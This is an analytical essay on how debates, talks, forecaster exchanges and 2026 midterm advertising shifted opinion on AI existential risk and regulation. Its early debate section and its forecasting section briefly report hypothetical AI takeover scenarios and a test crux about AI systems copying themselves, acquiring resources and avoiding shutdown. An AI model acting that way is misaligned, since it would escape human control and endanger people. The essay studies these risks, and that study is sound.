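On 22 June 2023, four scientists in Toronto debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, so the audience couldn't settle the matter by comparing credentials. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records the result.

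Rudyard Griffiths, who moderated the debate, interviewed the speakers beforehand for The Hub (2023). Tegmark described three ways that AI could wipe people out. An AI might kill us while pursuing a goal that conflicts with ours, as people kill off species when they clear a rainforest for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might get hold of a superintelligent AI. Or companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI might outcompete those that don't, until people are neither in control nor economically useful.

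LeCun called safety an engineering problem. He said asking for safe human-level AI today was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, because nobody had invented the design yet. He said engineers would start with systems that were much less intelligent than people and could be turned off, and would build those systems to have no desire to dominate. If they couldn't make the technology safe, they wouldn't build it.

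Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) summarizes what all four debaters said. He sides with Bengio and Tegmark and calls his account heavily biased. Bengio said he had thought superhuman AI was a long way off until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind, and that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years. Mitchell called the danger ungrounded speculation, said people have always feared new technology, and argued that the subject distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

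LeCun and Mitchell made different versions of the overhype argument. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible but said people would control it, while Mitchell denied that it was coming in the foreseeable future. LeCun also used the benefits argument when he warned that too much caution would stifle innovation. Nobody in von Wendt's summary mentions China, though LeCun said that good people would have more powerful AI than bad ones.

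The audience could only vote for or against the motion, so the votes don't show how large people thought the risk was. Tegmark put it above 10%, and LeCun compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping us out. Someone whose estimate fell from 30% to 10% during the debate could have voted for the motion both times.

### What the vote shows

Before the Munk debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The video ends with a result of 61% for and 39% against. According to von Wendt, the voting system had apparently failed, and the organizers had to ask people to vote by email. Nobody outside Munk Debates seems to know how many did. A reader of von Wendt's post later reported that the organizers had updated the result to 64% for and 36% against.

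LeCun and Mitchell won because the debate's rules give victory to the side that gains votes, though almost two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. Munk Debates reports their gain as 3%, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, reports 4%. Both could be right if 67% and 64% are rounded figures, since the real difference could then be anything from 2 to 4 points.

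In a 2023 notice, Munk Debates misread a net change of 3 points as meaning that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The net change would also have been 3 points if 20% of the audience had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 17% to Bengio and Tegmark's, even though more than a third would have changed sides.

Differences in who answered the email vote could have produced the whole swing. Suppose 1,000 people voted at the start, 670 for the motion and 330 against, and nobody changed their mind. If 50% of the supporters and 57% of the opponents then voted by email, the final count would be 335 to 188, or 64% to 36%. People who thought the skeptics had won might well have been slightly more eager to vote.

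Random switching would also shrink the majority, because the larger side has more people to lose. If a random 9% of each side had switched, the majority would have lost about 6 points (9% of 67) and gained about 3 (9% of 33), for a net loss of 3. Some random switching is likely when people without much of an opinion have to choose. At the start of an earlier debate on whether to trust AI's promises, 29% of voters called themselves undecided, according to VICE's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence*. The Munk figures include no undecided voters.

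The real shift may have been larger. Von Wendt counted a show of hands among the people visible behind the stage and got almost a tie, though they were a small part of the audience. He suspects that Mitchell's dismissiveness made LeCun look like a moderate, and that her points were familiar to everyone while Bengio and Tegmark's were hard to follow. One of his readers, by contrast, thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but moved towards Bengio, mostly because the reader already knew and agreed with everything the skeptics said. If audiences move most on arguments they haven't heard before, the worried side was at a disadvantage in June 2023, because Tegmark and others had publicly called for a pause in AI development that spring.

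The Munk vote shows at most that about 90 minutes of argument, with good speakers on both sides, did not move a worried audience very far.

### The Harvard book talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers an event held on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

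Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that large language models may be better able to understand human goals than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Soares could answer each objection as it came up.

The audience answered the same survey by phone before and after the event. The main question asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. The seven possible answers ranged from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people across both.

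The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The mean is a better measure of the change because Kestin and Soares scored each answer at the middle of its range. The median could therefore only move from one midpoint to another, and a few people moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" were enough to raise it by 20 points.

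| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The four groups started with similar estimates, so having more room to move doesn't explain why newcomers moved more. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to follow the objections. But only two experts moved at all, which could easily be chance.

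People answered the familiarity question only after the event, so what they heard there may have affected their answers. Someone who had just heard many new and alarming arguments might say she had known only a little before, while someone who had learned nothing new might say she had known a great deal. This could explain part of the pattern in the table.

People's average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among newcomers. Confidence should have fallen if Kestin's objections had left people torn between two good cases.

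### A moderator in place of an opponent

The warning gained support at Harvard, lost a little in Toronto, and seems to have backfired in the first AI Impacts round. The Harvard format probably explains some of this. Soares spoke first and could reply to every objection raised at the event. This is close to the kind of message that did best in O'Keefe's review, in which a speaker raises an objection and rebuts it. A moderator who collects objections also has less reason than LeCun to press a weak answer, and can't say, as LeCun can, that he builds these systems and isn't worried.

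But the audiences were also very different. The people at Harvard chose to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median answer was 50%, against 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers from which Kestin and Soares adapted their question. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters asked about the same sentence in a national poll in July 2023. We can't tell from Harvard how people who would never have come to the talk would have reacted to it.

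Forty people answered the first survey but can't be matched to the second. Some will have left early because they were bored or unconvinced, and including them could have reduced the average change.

The two people who wrote up the results were also on stage, one as the speaker and the other as the moderator. They acknowledge that the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. There was also no control group. That matters less than usual because nothing else is likely to have changed 29 people's estimates in a single hour, but it leaves open how much of the change came from the talk and how much from the conversation. A third survey right after Soares's 13-minute talk would have shown whether the objections reversed some of its effect.

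The wording of the question also required people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so someone convinced that governments would step in could not express that view in their answer.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a much longer exchange, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In a tournament the year before, the Institute had found that AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting events) disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Neither group had persuaded the other much, even though the organizers rewarded persuasive arguments. Some readers thought the superforecasters hadn't understood the case for worrying.

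To find out, the Institute recruited 22 people from the two extremes of opinion on AI risk. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the chance of extinction below 1%. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Most of this group were found through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

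The skeptics first read a series of essays that make the case for worrying about AI. Then the two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Afterwards, each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

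| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics appear to have won, since almost all of the change was towards their view.

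The participants' own explanations don't support that. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and many leading AI figures had signed a public statement on extinction. Only one gave a reason that looks like a lesson from the argument itself, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from AI causing extinction or collapse to AI taking control, and one gave no reason.

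This makes estimates of doom an awkward way to measure a warning's success. When a warning gets governments to act, people who believed it may reasonably become less worried, so a successful warning can look like a failure in a survey. The Harvard question avoids this problem because people are told to assume that nobody intervenes. The Institute could have addressed it by also collecting estimates in April and June from a few similar people who took no part in the discussions.

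### What the forecasters still disagreed about

Both sides expected AI to keep advancing. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group thought it more likely that AI systems would develop goals leading to human extinction, that a powerful AI could succeed in killing everyone, and that society would respond badly. The concerned group's median answer for the year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

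The gap was much smaller when the forecasts covered a thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or widespread misery. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. Many of the skeptics also found a 1% chance of disaster alarming. One wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. A researcher who measured only the estimates would have missed that some people in both groups might have voted for the same law.

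The participants also looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent testing group would find AI systems that could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. Skeptics gave little weight to multi-step theoretical arguments but said that a demonstration of these abilities would move them. The conservatives in the Engagious focus groups reacted similarly. They were unmoved by worried executives but took notice of an actual attack.

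Another good predictor of whether participants changed their estimates was whether others on their side did. Participants may have treated their colleagues' views as evidence, or simply followed the group.

The result is probably a poor guide to how ordinary voters would respond, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people for holding opposite views, and most had thought about the question for a long time. The participants were more like researchers who hold rival theories and agree to test them together. In a survey of such researchers, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

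### Deliberative polls

Participants in a deliberative poll are more representative of the general public because they are a random sample. The organizers survey them, have them discuss a policy question in a structured way, and then survey them again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these polls on AI.

The first was a forum for Meta in October 2023 on principles for how AI chatbots should deal with users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) compared the participants with a control group who answered the surveys without taking part. It used difference in differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change among the participants. If support for a rule rises from 60% to 68% among participants and from 61% to 64% in the control group, the estimated effect of the discussion is 5 points, not 8. The same method would have removed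 the effect of GPT-4 and the extinction statement from the forecasters' results, since a control group would have heard that news too.

In October 2025 the lab held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, again with control groups. The participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's law on AI, which covers algorithms that make or help to make decisions about people. In November 2025 the lab brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part, according to Stanford CDDRL, the university center that announced the event. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them.

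None of these deliberations was about catastrophe. The Colorado proposals, like the Program for Public Consultation's questions, concern software that screens loan and job applications. Companies that sell AI agents have little reason to pay for a discussion of whether agents might escape control.

Still, a deliberative poll on catastrophic risk that randomly assigned people to deliberate or to a control group would give the best available estimate of how a long and fair argument affects public opinion. The difference between the two groups would be the net effect, which neither the Munk Debate nor the Harvard talk could measure cleanly.

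### Three explanations for a small shift

Even a perfect deliberative poll would be hard to interpret if opinion barely moved. The warning and the counter-message might each have moved people if heard alone, but balanced out when heard together. People might already have made up their minds, so that neither message would have had any effect. Or most people might have started out so worried that a warning could hardly raise their answers.

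These explanations matter to a campaigner deciding whether to speak. If the messages cancel each other out, she will lose ground to her opponents by staying silent. If views are settled, nothing she says will make much difference. If support has reached a ceiling, a new warning will gain her nothing, but she could still lose support by leaving an attack unanswered.

Seeing both messages produces roughly the same result in all three cases, which is why researchers also need groups that see only one:

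| Explanation | People who hear only the warning | People who hear only the counter-message | People who hear both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Worry rises | Worry falls | Little change |
| Settled views | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Ceiling | Little change | Worry falls | Little change, or a fall |

The evidence from the events themselves is only suggestive. At the Munk Debate, 92% of the audience said they might change their minds, which suggests their views were not settled, though people like to think of themselves as open-minded. The yes-or-no vote also started at 67%, which left plenty of room to rise. If the small swing was real, the most likely explanation is that the two sides' arguments cancelled out, but the arguments may also have been too weak or too familiar to move anyone.

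On the Harvard question about global priorities, 73% already chose "strongly agree", the highest answer on the scale, before the event, and 85% did afterwards. Only 27% could move up, so the net rise of 12 points is equivalent to nearly half of that group.

Settled views best explain why the forecasters hardly changed their estimates. They had understood each other's arguments, and news about regulation did change some estimates. The skeptics also had little room to go lower, since an estimate of 0.1% can barely fall. Rosenberg and colleagues could check whether this hid any movement by measuring changes as ratios, because a fall from 0.1% to 0.01% is tenfold but only 0.09 percentage points.

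Debate organizers could run the missing groups cheaply by using online viewers. Each Munk speaker began with a six-minute statement. Organizers could randomly assign a quarter of viewers to watch only the two statements for the motion, a quarter only the two against, a quarter all four in random order, and a quarter an unrelated video, and ask everyone for an estimate before and after. Viewers who heard only one side could watch the rest of the debate after answering.

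## Rival campaign advertising in 2026

Unlike debates about AI, which people choose to watch, campaign advertising also reaches voters with no interest in the subject. In the 2026 midterm elections, both sides of the argument over AI regulation paid for ads through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they help.

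### Two networks and their money

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national law that overrides state rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave $25 million, then backed out of a second $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The network's stated mission combines the race and benefits arguments. It opposes policies that would hold back innovation, slow the spread of AI's benefits or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

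Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and opposes freezing state laws before adequate federal ones exist. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. The nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs between April and June, according to filings cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. If the nonprofit followed Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, but outsiders can't check because the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors.

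| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spending, 2025–26 | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |

These totals add up to about $117 million. Tech Influence Watch, an independent tracker, counts only $79 million from all AI super PACs in House and Senate races. The networks' totals probably include state races and other advertising that the tracker leaves out.

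### What the advertisements said

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, had catalogued over 175 of the advertisements by August, and researchers told Jenkins that most did not discuss AI as an issue. That finding suits the group, which accuses the industry of hiding its aims, but The Texas Tribune reported the same about the advertisements in Texas. It also noted that polls show most voters are skeptical of AI.

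| Advertisement | Who paid | Message |
|---|---|---|
| For Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas | American Mission | He is a "MAGA warrior" who supports technology investment in Texas to "defeat China" |
| For Jessica Steinmann, a Republican in Texas | American Mission | She will advance American innovation, support the police and make life more affordable |
| Against Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York | Super PACs tied to OpenAI's investors | Laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" |
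| For Byron Donalds, a Republican in Florida | Public First | He appears to oppose overriding state AI laws |

None of these ads contains a catastrophe warning or the overhype argument. Gober's comes closest to the race argument, but it says only that Texas should invest in technology to beat China, not that safety rules would get in the way.

Both sides used race language. Public First's network spent about $234,000 supporting Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican who told the Tribune that she favors American dominance over China in AI through clear, uniform rules that leave room for innovation. In Florida, both networks advertised for Donalds. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting him for governor, and he later came out in favor of state regulations that its funders oppose.

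Two networks with opposite aims spent tens of millions of dollars, but voters in most places never saw opposing messages about AI. The networks usually chose different races, and their ads there were usually about other issues.

### The New York primary

The main exception was the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 in New York's 12th congressional district, in the middle of Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Groups that favor safety rules spent $19 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

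Public First's network spent about $13 million of the $19 million through its Jobs and Democracy PAC, by Tech Influence Watch's count, though other reports give $15 million. Separate groups spent the rest. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, or 42% of everything they spent on primaries nationwide.

Bores lost despite having more than twice as much AI money behind him, but his loss does not show that the case against regulation won. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. After winning, he pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. Voters who wanted tighter control of AI companies could therefore choose either man, and voters whom the attacks had turned against regulation gained nothing by switching to Lasher.

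Bores's advantage in money also nearly disappears once other donors are included. Lasher was already the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help him. Together with the $8 million of attacks on Bores, that makes $18 million against Bores and $19 million supporting him.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in telling candidates that such attacks backfire. Bores's support also rose as his allies spent $19 million and voters got to know the candidates, so the polls can't show which of these was responsible.

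Nobody knows how Bores would have done without this advertising. Even if his share of the vote would have been the same, the two campaigns might have cancelled each other out, or neither might have moved anyone. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because nearly all the district's voters could see both sides' advertisements, and there was no comparable district where only one side advertised.

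The spending may have been aimed more at other politicians than at voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to politicians, with Leading the Future threatening those who push for regulation and Public First promising to protect them. Leading the Future could therefore change policy without persuading any voters, for example if a legislator in another state dropped a bill to avoid $8 million of attacks.

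### The November results

By the general election on 3 November, the two networks had mostly stopped fighting each other. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. Five days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

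Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. The difference mostly reflects which races each network entered, because many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats.

In its largest spending on a close race, super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the advertisements accused Graham of caring more about promoting President Trump's data center than about residents' living costs. The contest was over AI, but the danger in question was a higher cost of living rather than a catastrophe.

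The race in Montana's first district was closer to a real contest between AI groups. American Mission spent about $590,000 supporting the Republican Aaron Flint. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organizers founded in June to oppose Leading the Future, spent more than $1 million against him, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Flint lost. The side that spent more won in Montana but lost in Manhattan.

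Republicans lost in many places where no AI group advertised. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. Newsweek reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records it rated as favorable to AI, but that figure means little without the equivalent share among Republicans who kept their seats.

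Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. These votes are better evidence of public opinion than candidate elections because they didn't involve a candidate's party or personality, but they were about data centers, not the risk of extinction.

Both sides interpreted the results in their own favor. Carson called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", while Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that no AI regulation can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The most interesting comment came from Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, who told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". This fits the 2018 experiment in which the stay-ahead message did not raise support for military investment, but Joynes was interpreting an election that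 her party lost for many reasons.

Public opinion did turn against AI. In a March NBC poll, 57% said its risks outweighed its benefits, and in the network's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. The questions and samples differ, and several hacks that used AI came between the two polls. Since most of the industry's advertisements contained no argument that AI was safe or useful, the change doesn't show that such arguments fail when people hear them.

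### What research says about opposed campaigns

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman argue in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate is zero. They combined 40 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted some voters, chosen at random, and left others alone, and found an average effect of zero. They then ran nine more, which also averaged zero.

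These results are less discouraging for advertisers than they sound, because both groups of voters in the experiments still hear the rest of the campaign, including the opponent's messages. The experiments therefore measure what one more message adds, not what the whole campaign adds. A campaign that went silent might still lose votes. Most of the new evidence also comes from personal contact, such as doorstep conversations, rather than television.

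The New York race was also a primary, so the estimate doesn't apply to it. In a general election, most people vote for their usual party whatever they see on television. All the candidates in a Democratic primary are Democrats, so advertising can matter more.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested advertisements in 59 randomized experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. The effects were small and varied little with the message, the sender or the audience. If that holds for ads about AI, a network would gain little by switching themes. But the finding may not apply to House races, because most House candidates are less well known than presidential candidates.

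*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) examines actual election results from 2000 to 2018. One of its methods compares similar neighboring places that saw different amounts of advertising because they were in different television markets. The paper finds that advertising affects results, and much more in races for lower offices than in presidential ones.

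This method detects an effect when one side advertises more than the other. When both sides buy the same amount, the effects can cancel in the final vote, even though either side would lose votes if it stopped. This would explain why rivals keep spending even though the results never seem to change.

A governor's campaign let Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomize about $2 million of its television and radio advertising for *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* They chose at random when the television ads started in each market and how many ran. The effect on voters' opinions faded very quickly. An AI group that advertises in the spring may therefore have little effect on opinion by November, regardless of who replies.

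### No published test of these advertisements

Neither the networks nor any academics appear to have published a randomized test of the networks' 2026 advertisements. Candidates have little reason to help with one because, as The New Republic points out, no campaign will willingly stop advertising to find out whether it works.

An online experiment avoids that problem by showing the advertisements to volunteers, but it has to be very large. To detect a 1-point change in vote share in an evenly divided race, with the same 80% power as before, each group needs

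2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,200 people.

The 0.25 is the variance of a vote when voters split evenly between two candidates. A four-group test of an advertisement and its reply would need about 157,000 people. A test that measured how strongly people support regulation would need far fewer, because a message about AI can change that opinion by several points without changing anyone's vote.

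Campaigns often commission smaller experiments of this kind privately to decide which advertisement to run. If either network publishes its own results, readers should ask how many advertisements it tested. If a sponsor tests 40 advertisements that have no effect, it should expect about one to look significantly helpful by chance at the usual two-sided 5% level, and it would want to publicize that one.
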